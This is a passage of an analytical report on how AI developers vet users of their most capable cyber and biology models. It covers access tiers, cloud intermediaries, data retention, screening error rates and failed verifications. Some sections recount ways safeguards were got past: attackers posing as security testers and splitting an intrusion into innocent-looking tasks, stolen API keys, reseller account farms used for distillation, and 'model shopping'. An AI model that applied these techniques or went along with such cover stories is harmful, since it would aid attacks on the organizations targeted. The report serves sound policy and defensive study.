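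Applicants for Red Team Access must support their application with outside evidence. An established testing company can show a recognized accreditation, full membership in FIRST (an international association of security response teams), or a recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. One of these is enough to complete that part of the application, but it doesn't guarantee approval. Some are harder to get than others, since accreditation may take months while a single discovery can earn a CVE credit.

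A smaller firm that has none of these must have a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. The age requirement makes it harder for an attacker to register a company and apply the same week. It also excludes new firms founded by experienced testers, unless one of the testers gets the firm a CVE credit.

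Companies with their own red teams (staff who attack the company's systems to test its defenses) must show they have a serious security program, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. They also name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic accepts sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

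For Specialized Access, applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. Defense Access is usually a better fit for a company that only operates critical infrastructure.

According to its October page, Anthropic may also reject an organization for reasons that have little to do with skill. It considers whether a government could compel the organization to hand over its access and whether someone could divert the model's help to another purpose. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A company in a supported country with only local owners would satisfy the ownership rule but could still fail these criteria.

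### Security after approval

An approved organization can give access only to people on the team it named in its application. Its administrator must assign the program to a particular workspace or role, and can't use the default API workspace. In the two higher tiers, every administrator of an API organization counts toward the user limit. If the organization exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

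The API key rules guard against the use of stolen keys. Until 15 December 2026, Defense customers may use keys that expire within seven days. After that, they must use methods such as Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's software proves its identity to a trusted system and receives a temporary credential. The higher tiers already require administrators to turn API keys off. Red Team and Specialized customers must also run background checks on staff and use devices the organization controls, but Anthropic asks them only to attest that they do so.

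Anthropic also requires customers to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until that service is available, a security team whose clients forbid any retention can't join the program without an exemption.

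Approval covers an organization's work on its own systems. To use Claude on a client's systems, the organization needs separate permission for each service. Its staff must operate Claude and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work.

### Withholding the model or vetting its users

Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program protect against different failures. Under Glasswing, people without access to Mythos Preview couldn't use a jailbreak because they couldn't send the model requests. Keeping the model from the public also guarded against dangerous uses Anthropic hadn't thought to block and prevented rivals from distilling it through thousands of ordinary accounts. However, the main barrier didn't stop a dishonest employee at a partner organization or someone who had stolen that employee's credentials.

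Releasing a model widely makes Anthropic rely more on its classifiers, because anyone in a supported country can try to get around them, including people who would never pass the vetting. But it also lets Anthropic give most customers the model's ordinary abilities and reserve identity checks, evidence and reviews for those whose work is blocked. This meets Wybitul's condition for fair verification, since the check can give users access they would otherwise be refused.

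Anthropic now combines the two designs. The public gets Fable, and approved customers get Mythos, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards. This arrangement resembles the permission-checking layer that Shah and colleagues proposed. Anthropic therefore withholds mainly the looser safeguards from the public, and the protection depends on how well Fable's classifiers work.

Under Glasswing, a volunteer who maintained widely used software couldn't examine it with Mythos Preview unless Anthropic chose her or an organization she worked with. She can now apply for Defense Access with a passport and a description of her work. The program still excludes people in unsupported countries and employees of companies registered there. It also leaves freelance penetration testers without the offensive help they need, even if they are better qualified than many people on an approved team.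 A freelancer could register a company, but without an accreditation or a CVE credit in its name, the company would need to be a year old and have a second certified tester.

Withholding a model makes the most sense for a limited time. If selected defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool, even a few months could matter. As other developers release models with similar abilities, the benefit shrinks and the harm to excluded defenders grows. Anthropic's move from Glasswing in April to individual access in October fits this reasoning. But the people who maintain vulnerable software also need to get access, and a two-day review gives Anthropic little time to distinguish them from applicants who show a real passport but invent their project.

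## Who checks the user when the model is reached through another company?

Many people use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without an account at either company. For example, a software firm might access Claude through Amazon's cloud, build a research assistant on it and sell the assistant to hospitals. Each company in the chain normally checks only its direct customer, so the model's developer can know the software firm well without knowing who typed a request.

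### What each company knows

The software firm has its users' logins and network addresses. The cloud platform bills the firm and receives requests from the firm's server, so it usually doesn't see the user's own address. The facts are typically split like this:

| Company | Whose name and payment details it has | Whose network address it sees | What happens to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | Its users', if it asks | The user's | Receives them first |
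| Cloud platform | The application maker's | The application's server | Processes them and may keep them |
| Developer selling directly | The application maker's | The application's server | Processes them and usually keeps them for a time |
| Developer selling through a cloud | Only what customers give it separately | Often nobody's | Depends on the platform |

A reseller adds another company to the chain, with a customer list that the developer may never see.

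The separation is strictest on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models. AWS runs a copy of the model developer's software in accounts the developer can't enter. AWS says developers therefore can't access Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.

Under AWS's original rules, described in an earlier version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated classifiers checked for violations and nobody read the prompts. AWS could share only the classifiers' metrics with developers. If AWS suspected abuse, it emailed the account holder, who could lose access to Bedrock for not responding.

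### Microsoft's registration forms

In 2023, companies that wanted to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud had to apply and describe their intended use, as Microsoft told CIO Dive. An early version of the rules, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, restricted the service to approved enterprise customers and partners. They chose their uses from a list, could use the models only for those, and had to submit another form to add one. This was much stricter than OpenAI's own account checks in 2024.

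Microsoft later required registration only for particular models. *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* lists o1 as one of them in December 2024. In September 2025, Microsoft required registration for GPT-5 but not for the smaller versions, and customers with access to o3 did not have to apply again (Microsoft, 2025). On Azure, Microsoft's criteria thus seem to have replaced the ID check that OpenAI introduced with o3.

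By June 2026, Microsoft let Azure customers use most models without registering. They still had to register to use models it designated "Limited Access", or to turn off content filters or abuse monitoring. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program could ask to turn these off. In September, Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra through its own limited access program, so it still vets customers for at least some of the most capable models.

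### Amazon's one-time form

Amazon asks for less. In October 2025, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* that customers no longer had to activate models one by one. Anthropic's models still required a one-time form. The form asks for the company's name, website and industry, the intended users and the use cases, according to AWS's technical reference *PutUseCaseForModelAccess*.

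AWS grants access immediately after the customer submits the form, so nobody reviews the answers first. One submission can cover every account in a large organization. Customers who send their requests through `bedrock-mantle`, an alternative Bedrock address, don't need the form. The answers might help an investigator later, but the form can't stop someone from getting access by inventing a company.

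### How Anthropic vets cloud customers

For its cyber program, Anthropic does the vetting itself, whichever company sells the model. Applicants who use a cloud platform need a free Anthropic account, which requires no billing information, and have to link it to their cloud account. According to Anthropic, the arrangements in October 2026 were:

| Route to Claude | How applicants link their account | Further conditions |
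|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | No linking needed | The program's usual conditions |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Enter the AWS account number and create a "verification role" in that account | None specific to this route |
| Amazon Bedrock | Same as above | Only for customers with a data retention exemption |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Enter the project ID and run a command | Must accept data retention and turn on data sharing with Anthropic |
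| Microsoft Foundry | Enter the subscription and directory IDs and run commands | Must deploy a Claude model first |
| Other companies' apps | Open an enrollment link supplied by the app | Only on participating apps, and not for the highest tier |

The role or command matters because anyone could type in another company's account number. Only someone with sufficient rights inside the account can complete the link, so Anthropic learns that the business it vetted also controls the account that will send the requests. Google customers have to repeat the process for each of up to ten projects and turn on data sharing for each model and location. Customers on the cloud platforms get access to Mythos about five business days after approval.

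OpenAI also approves Bedrock customers' applications for Trusted Access itself, although its August 2026 terms apply a separate services agreement to those customers.

Customers can join the program through Bedrock only if Anthropic has exempted them from data retention. Anthropic explained in October that the program normally requires people to review automated safety flags, and that Bedrock did not yet support this review. Exempted customers don't need it, presumably because Anthropic already trusts them.

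AWS describes Bedrock differently. AWS's *Data retention*, in a copy from 23 October, says AWS may review customers' content when a developer requires it. AWS may have added this after Anthropic wrote its explanation, or AWS's review may not meet the cyber program's requirements.

### What if nobody keeps the prompts?

Monitoring is also harder under zero data retention, even when the customer buys directly from the developer. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or coordinates several accounts. The decomposition attacks described earlier also rely on requests being checked one at a time.

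This helps explain OpenAI's April 2026 warning of limits on permissive cyber models. On third-party platforms, OpenAI also knows less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

In June, Anthropic required business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this policy with OpenAI's. AWS told Bedrock customers to choose a setting that let it share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, whose staff could review them.

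Some customers had chosen Bedrock because model developers couldn't see their data. In InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), the cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that the data-sharing requirement destroyed Bedrock's value as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers. A customer with health records had a privacy contract with AWS but not with Anthropic, and asked whether one would be available. On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to both models for a different reason, a US export-control directive.

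By late October, Bedrock customers could use Fable again, and AWS had taken over the monitoring. AWS keeps all Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (4 November copy) says AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's models, except the freely downloadable ones, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic and checks it automatically.

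This keeps customers' data inside AWS. But if an attacker sent some requests through Bedrock and others through Anthropic's own API, neither company would have all the prompts.

### Looking for patterns without reading prompts

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems look for patterns across related requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The customer keeps the prompts and answers in storage it controls. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it. The customer can share the relevant text if it appeals.

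OpenAI also has a version in which it stores the text, and it said in August that the customer would control the encryption keys. By late November, it required Private Safety Processing for any GPT-6 Cyber project that used zero data retention.

This works best when an honest company has a dishonest user, because the company can read the prompts and close the account. If the company itself is the attacker, OpenAI can still cut it off but can't read the text to check whether the alert was right, and the company has no reason to help.

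OpenAI said in November that it can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read requests that the classifiers flag. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, so an attacker would have time to stop. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

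Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are similar. On Bedrock, eligible customers have zero data retention until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS says the plan is to let these customers supply the storage and manage the encryption keys.

Companies can also limit how much of their work a developer or cloud platform can see. OpenAI's approved customers can turn zero data retention on or off for each project, and Bedrock customers can allow human review in one project and forbid it in others. So a bank could accept monitoring for its security team without exposing its customers' chatbot conversations. Allowing review on Bedrock doesn't make AWS keep data from models that don't require it, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

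GPT-6 Cyber's default allowlist of network addresses gives OpenAI some evidence that a request comes from the approved company. OpenAI can't use it to tell employees apart, though, because all requests that pass through the same server show the same address.

### Blocking one user of an application

An application can use OpenAI's safety identifier, the scrambled user ID described earlier, to help its developer tell users apart. Because each user's identifier stays the same across requests, OpenAI can distinguish one user who sent forty suspicious questions from forty users who sent one each.

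OpenAI suggests sending a session ID for users who aren't logged in. A random account number protects the user better than a hashed email address, because anyone who suspects a particular address can hash it the same way and compare the results.

In November 2026, the identifier was still optional, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if an organization sends no identifiers, the whole organization can lose access to the restricted model over suspicious activity. If it does send them, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. These suspensions appear to last seven days. Under zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks suspicious requests individually.

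OpenAI's checks for dangerous biology and chemistry are harsher. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier completely, and it says it currently can't reverse the block. An application could presumably restore a wrongly blocked user's access by assigning a new identifier, but it could also do this for someone who did break the rules. OpenAI therefore tells applications to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

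Identifiers can also pass through intermediaries such as Vercel, whose gateway lets an application reach models from several developers through one connection. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (September 2026 version), the gateway forwards the identifier to whichever provider serves the request, including Azure, Bedrock and Google's cloud. AWS is the provider on Bedrock, so Anthropic may never see the identifier, even though it is in Anthropic's format.

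### Following one request

Suppose a security firm has passed OpenAI's business verification and obtained Daybreak Blue for its analysts. The firm also sells a coding assistant built on GPT-6 Sol. A stranger signs up for the assistant with a new email address and asks it for a working exploit for a known vulnerability.

The firm's server receives the stranger's question, his email address and a network address that may belong to a VPN. It forwards the question with an identifier and an API key from the assistant's project, which has standard safeguards. OpenAI recognizes the key as belonging to a verified firm. It also sees the question, the server's address and the identifier, but it can't identify the stranger from any of these.

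The model will probably refuse to write the attack. If the stranger keeps trying, OpenAI can suspend his identifier. He can then sign up again with another email address, and OpenAI will see a new user unless the firm recognizes him. Only the firm has proved its identity. Litan, the Gartner analyst, pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI's check covered organizations, not their individual users, according to IT Brew.

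OpenAI makes its customers responsible for checking their own users. Customers with zero data retention must ensure that their users follow OpenAI's policies, but OpenAI's data-control rules do not specify an ID check. These customers could ask users for a passport, but a coding assistant that did so would probably lose users to one that didn't.

If the firm sent the assistant's traffic through its Daybreak project, the stranger could get the reduced refusals that OpenAI approved for the firm's analysts. OpenAI's August 2026 terms don't allow this without its written consent, and the terms for government access prohibit resale and customer-facing traffic altogether.

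Anthropic's cyber program has a similar limit. In October, companies could apply to do security work for clients, but could only express interest in offering products that customers use themselves.

Anthropic divides those products into "constrained" and "unconstrained". A constrained product might be a scanner that customers can start but can't direct, and that never shows them the model's raw output. An unconstrained product might let customers type their own instructions, as the stranger did. Before approving an unconstrained product, Anthropic would have to decide whether the company must vet its users as carefully as Anthropic vetted the company.

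## How well do the checks keep misusers out?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether verifying customers reduces the misuse of AI models. Such a study would compare similar groups of verified and unverified customers and count the misusers in each. It would be hard to run because misusers are rare, so the groups would have to be very large, and because the developer could count only the misusers it caught.

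The closest research measures how much models help people who ask for something harmful. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that 88.5% of models' answers scored low on actionability, or how directly a criminal could use them. Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts got more answers than asking openly, but those answers were rarely very useful. A check can't prevent much harm if the model gives an attacker little help. However, the testers made little effort to get around the safeguards and tested only text conversations, whereas in the worst known incidents, models carried out parts of the attack themselves.

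Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators found them. The analysis doesn't show how many misusers Anthropic missed, or whether verified customers were less likely to be banned.

### A screening example with invented numbers

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a trusted access program, and 10 of them are malicious. The check stops 9 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, since developers don't publish the real ones.

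One misuser gets in, and the developer turns away about 5,000 legitimate applicants. The share of misusers falls from 1 in 10,000 applicants to about 1 in 95,000 approved customers. But a refusal is very weak evidence of bad intent, because only 9 of the roughly 5,000 people refused are misusers.

The results change a lot with the rates:

| Malicious applicants | Share of them stopped | Share of others wrongly refused | Misusers admitted | Legitimate applicants refused |
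|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 1 | About 5,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 1 | About 1,000 |
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 5 | About 1,000 |
| 10 | 99% | 20% | 0.1 | About 20,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 10 | About 5,000 |

The 0.1 means one misuser would get in for every ten groups of applicants this size. Compared with the first row, the stricter check refuses 15,000 more honest people to keep out 0.9 misusers on average. That would be absurd if the misuser wanted help with spam, but might be reasonable if he wanted help with a pandemic virus. Applicants who are turned away lose little except time and personal data if the ordinary model already refused their requests.

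Letting people try again admits more legitimate applicants, but also more misusers. If everyone got three attempts with independent results, only about 12 legitimate applicants would fail all three, instead of 5,000 failing one. Each misuser's chance of getting in would rise from 10% to 27%, so between two and three would succeed on average. In practice, the attempts aren't independent, because software that can't read someone's passport today will probably have the same problem tomorrow. Retries therefore help honest applicants less than calculated here. A misuser who changes his documents or story each time may benefit more.

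The count leaves out deterrence. If 20 people wanted to misuse the model and the passport requirement deterred 10 of them, the check kept out 19 of 20, not 9 of 10. But some of those 10 may have gone to another model or bought access to someone else's account. The check may also have deterred honest people who didn't want to send a selfie to a contractor, and they don't appear among the 5,000.

It also leaves out traceability, which can limit the harm done by the one misuser who gets in. A developer that links suspicious requests to a named customer within two days gives him much less time to do harm than one that takes two months, and it can recognize him if he applies again. Traceability is less useful against people whom the police can't reach or who used someone else's documents.

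Finally, the count covers only people who apply. Someone who steals an approved customer's API key never faces the check.

### Thousands of false accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

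This is one company's account of its competitors, and TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly. Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But it made specific claims, saying it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's activity to that company's public product plans. Its account also has some support from OpenAI, which, according to Just Security, told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

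The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so most could have looked ordinary. The developers got access through commercial resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic. The network mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Limiting each person to one verified account, as OpenAI now does, would probably have helped most. A reseller would have needed thousands of willing people with valid documents. It could have paid people to verify accounts, which is expensive, or sent more traffic through fewer accounts, which is easier to notice. A check on who owned the customer would have found less, because the reseller stood between Anthropic and the company that wanted the data. Content filters had little to flag because the requests were for things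 like programming and data analysis.

Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking for patterns across many accounts. It then strengthened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programs, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Making access easier for a deserving group also gives other people a reason to pretend they belong to it.

The timing of checks may matter too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Requiring a fresh check for each new model could at least have slowed this switch.

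### Attackers who said they were defenders

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more dangerous case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude to try to break into the systems of roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases, and Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, although some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

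The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They gave it tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic's rules already prohibited use from China, but the group still gained access.

An ID check alone might not have stopped them either, because a state can supply real people with real passports. Checking the operators' claims about their employer, as Anthropic now does for Red Team Access, would have been more useful, because the group would have needed time to take over a real security firm's account or build a convincing front company. But a firm's contract with one client doesn't show that it has permission to test the next target.

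This evidence also matters only if the classifiers recognize offensive work and block it for users without trusted access. If they let the separate tasks of an attack through, as Claude did in 2025, an attacker has no reason to apply for trusted access.

The length and intensity of the activity eventually exposed the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Monitoring limited the damage, but only after some intrusions had succeeded.

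### Stolen keys and real credentials

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. They stole AI API keys from some of their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

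Limits on the stolen key might have helped, but verifying its owner more carefully wouldn't have, since the owner was a victim. Under the seven-day limit in Anthropic's cyber program, the thieves would have lost access within a week unless they could steal a new key. Accepting requests only from the customer's own network, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, would have been another obstacle.

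One of the attackers also claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a service companies use to pay people who report security flaws. He said the money came from two of the companies he had broken into and extorted. If this is true, he could have shown a reviewer real evidence of helping companies fix their systems. Anthropic accepts similar evidence, credit for a published flaw, in support of applications to Red Team Access. Such evidence shows that applicants have the skills they claim, but a criminal can have the same skills and some of the same achievements.

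Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation, which is the most encouraging finding for restricted access. In the other cases, attackers used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is consistent with the restrictions working, but there are other possible explanations. Fable had been available for less than three months by the end of the period, and only selected organizations could use Mythos. Opus may have been good enough for the attackers' purposes. Anthropic may also have failed to detect some misuse.

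The report doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison for ID checks either, because Anthropic introduced them in the middle of the period and only for some users.

### The fault in Daybreak Blue

A check can also fail because the developer makes a mistake. In a mid-November 2026 copy of its troubleshooting page, OpenAI says it corrected a "technical issue" in its verification process, which it calls "our error", and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It emailed the users and asked them to verify again. It reviews the new applications under its current requirements and does not guarantee approval.

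OpenAI doesn't say what went wrong, how many accounts it affected or how long the fault lasted. OpenAI had probably approved people who hadn't properly completed the check, since a fault that only caused wrong refusals would have left no access to remove. Nothing indicates that any of them misused the models.

The screening example assumes a steady error rate, but software faults cause errors in bursts. A check that normally stops 90% of misusers might stop none for a week if the software skips a step. Attackers who applied that week would get through by luck, and any who discovered the fault could tell others.

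This fault was probably not very dangerous, because Blue made almost no difference in OpenAI's August test of advanced offensive requests. The same fault in Daybreak Red could have mattered far more. OpenAI could also identify the affected accounts and withdraw their access, which it could not have done if it had given those users a model to download. The honest users among them lost access too.

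### Can developers deal with sharing, spoofing and false intent?

Marshall and colleagues, the biosecurity researchers who proposed the three sets of biology questions, named shared credentials, spoofing and hidden intent among the main obstacles to vetted access. OpenAI and Anthropic have measures against each, but some are stronger than others.

OpenAI requires hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts, which makes it much harder for a stranger to sign in with a stolen password. The keys do less to prevent voluntary sharing, because a researcher can hand one to a colleague. Limits on the number of users, such as Anthropic's 75 for Red Team Access, discourage an organization from opening the program to everyone, but they don't show who is using an approved employee's computer.

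To prevent spoofing, both companies require a physical document and may ask for a live selfie. Neither gives an error rate for these checks, so it is unclear how often a good forgery gets through. A selfie also doesn't help detect a fake organization. Anthropic requires some firms to be at least a year old, but a patient attacker could wait that long.

Intent is the hardest thing to check, because an applicant with real documents and a real job can still lie about his plans. Developers mostly deal with this by monitoring customers after approval and withdrawing access from those who break the rules. This has a reasonable chance of working against cyberattacks, which often involve a lot of activity. The 2025 espionage campaign, for example, reached several requests per second. Victims may also notice a break-in and report it.

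Monitoring offers less protection against misuse in biology. A scientist who wants to make a weapon might ask one question a week, and each could fit an approved vaccine project. There may be no victim to raise the alarm until it is too late. Withdrawing access then prevents further questions, but he keeps the answers he already has. Checks before approval therefore matter more, although they can't establish intent either.

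Withdrawing access also works better when the user can't easily come back. The resellers' accounts were cheap to replace, so banning them one at a time achieved little. A ban tied to a passport is harder to get around. OpenAI can also withdraw only part of a user's access: it says that someone who loses Daybreak access keeps their ChatGPT account and existing chats. A mistaken decision therefore does less harm, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence.

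### How much time does restricted access buy?

An identity check keeps a capability from attackers only while they can't get it elsewhere. The usual alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the requests. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Marshall and colleagues cite this estimate when they warn that open models are steadily catching up.

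The four-month estimate is for general capability, and the delay for cyberattacks could be longer or shorter. It could be longer because OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber extra training for security work, which an open model with similar general abilities may lack. It could be shorter because a weaker model may be good enough with the right tools, and Anthropic notes that anyone can now download software that organizes AI agents into an automated attack.

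If the general figure did apply to cyber work, an open model would have matched GPT-5.3-Codex (released in February 2026) by about June, and one would match GPT-6 Astra (released in September) by about January 2027. Attackers would also have had an open model comparable to Mythos Preview from August, two months before Anthropic let independent defenders apply for Mythos.

The delay recurs with each more capable closed model, so attackers who rely on open models would always be about four months behind. The value of that delay depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. Four months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not enough for a public-health agency to develop and stockpile vaccines for every virus that a model might help someone modify.

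A less strict competitor can shorten the delay further. Marshall and colleagues tested what they call "model shopping", in which someone refused by one model tries another. In their July 2026 test, about 60% of the biology questions that models should refuse to anonymous users got an answer from at least one of four leading closed models. Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total. Using Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside GPT-5.5 raised the number of answered questions by 9.3% over GPT-5.5 alone. Anthropic's strictness therefore offered little protection for questions that a competing model answered equally well.

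People who use open models gain little by trying several. Adding five more models to DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive in the test, raised the number of restricted questions answered only from 379 to 388. Even the most cautious open model in the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused fewer than half of the questions. The remaining obstacle is that the answers may not be good enough to use, and the researchers didn't grade them.

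Developers might one day be able to restrict parts of an open model too. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained models whose extra abilities work only with a secret key. The key is a set of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Without the key, the same file works as an ordinary model.

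The researchers tested this with harmless abilities. In one test, they taught a model 400 facts about invented people, and it recalled all of them with the key and none without it. But their models had only 180 million and 650 million parameters, far fewer than the most capable models have, and the method has to be used from the start of training. The method also gives up the main advantages of an API. If an approved scientist gave the complete key to someone else, the developer couldn't see how that person used the model or take the key back.

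## Which business frictions slowed adoption?

Failed checks, privacy worries and the fear of losing customers made identity verification harder to introduce. The evidence that these problems existed is good, but the evidence that they delayed the access programs is much weaker. OpenAI decided against asking every new user for an ID to keep sign-up easy. But the programs for biology and cybersecurity mostly appeared when a developer judged that its models had become risky enough to need them.

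| Friction | Who bears it | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it slowed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or expired checks | Customers | Strong: many complaints, partly confirmed by OpenAI staff | Weak |
| Giving biometric data to a vendor | Customers | Strong for the objections, weak for actual harm at Persona | Weak |
| Lost sign-ups | Developers | Moderate: OpenAI's product lead described the concern | Moderate, but only for checks on every user |
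| Reviews, support and appeals | Developers | Moderate: visible in support replies, but without cost figures | Indirect |
| Customers switching to other models | Developers | A few cases, caused by refusals, not ID checks | None |

### Customers who couldn't finish the check

Complaints about OpenAI's organization verification began within days of its launch in April 2025 and continued into 2026. The forum lists related threads beneath posts, with reply and view counts. The earlier counts below date from autumn 2025 and come from the list under a post by dalisoft (2025) in *Organization could not be verified*. The later counts date from 30 April 2026 at the earliest and come from the list under a post by OpenAI_Support (2025) in *Verify Organization" Issue*.

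| Thread | Replies and views, autumn 2025 | Replies and views, April 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to verify organization | 36 and 6,360 | 43 and 8,551 |
| Organization Verification failed after identity verification | 62 and 3,924 | 67 and 5,703 |
| Verification issue on second attempt | 24 and 1,973 | 42 and 3,312 |
| O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken | 21 and 1,614 | 26 and 2,061 |

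These numbers can't give a failure rate. One customer can post several times, staff answers count as replies, and people who pass verification rarely write about it. OpenAI also has not said how many organizations tried to verify.

OpenAI's staff confirmed some of the problems in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, explaining that a customer could show a valid ID and still fail because the organization had triggered an "integrity flag". They said some of OpenAI's biggest spenders still had to verify because an exemption depended on factors such as the age of the account and a good billing record, as well as spending. OpenAI had warned at launch, Biometric Update reported, that some organizations might not qualify, but a customer who failed after photographing a passport could easily assume that the passport was the problem.

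Other verifications failed because the customer had already used their ID for another organization, or because a recently upgraded account was stuck in an outdated state. In *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, staff acknowledged "a few bumps", including that the button for requesting a new link might not work after a failed attempt. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI's support account wrote that it was looking into the problem, and two days later vb (2025) said on the forum that the team had deployed another fix.

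Because OpenAI often didn't allow retries, a small technical fault could lock a customer out. One customer's session timed out before he saw any result. In the reply he posted in *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, OpenAI support advised him to generate a new link and then said that retries were not supported. Someone later resolved his case, although he didn't know who. Support staff could apparently get some cases fixed, but customers had no reliable way to ask for this.

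In 2026, a customer who wanted to use OpenAI's gpt-image-2 model failed the identity check, possibly because of a poor photo. Another forum user suggested opening a new account, so he paid $5 for one and failed again. According to his posts in *Problem with verification on platform*, support then told him he could register more accounts using variations of the same email address. The process pushed an honest customer into opening several accounts, which identity checks are supposed to discourage. Following support's advice would also be risky now, since OpenAI's August 2026 rules warn that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access.

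Companies had verification problems that individuals didn't. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, an employee started the check from a staff account, but the company's authorized representative showed the ID. The system rejected the mismatch, and then none of the organization's owners could restart the process, so the company couldn't publish its app. In *Verify organization success bug / loop*, a supplier complained that it couldn't deliver its product because a client had passed Persona's check but received nothing from OpenAI.

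Documents caused some verification failures. OpenAI rejects expired IDs and temporary paper licenses, so a driver waiting for a replacement card needs another document. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an applicant blamed a language mismatch in the software that reads the ID. He had his documents ready, but staff told him they couldn't reset the check.

### Giving an ID to Persona

Some customers could have passed the check but didn't want to take it. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* raises the concern that biometric data might be sold if a vendor went bankrupt, or stolen by hackers. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer objected to having to verify just to use the API and refused.

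Persona's reputation got worse in February 2026. Researchers found 2,456 files on a publicly accessible Persona test site, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). The files showed that Persona's software could perform 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked a person to terrorism or espionage. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, vmfunc, one of the researchers, described the exposed code as belonging to the company that verifies people's ChatGPT accounts.

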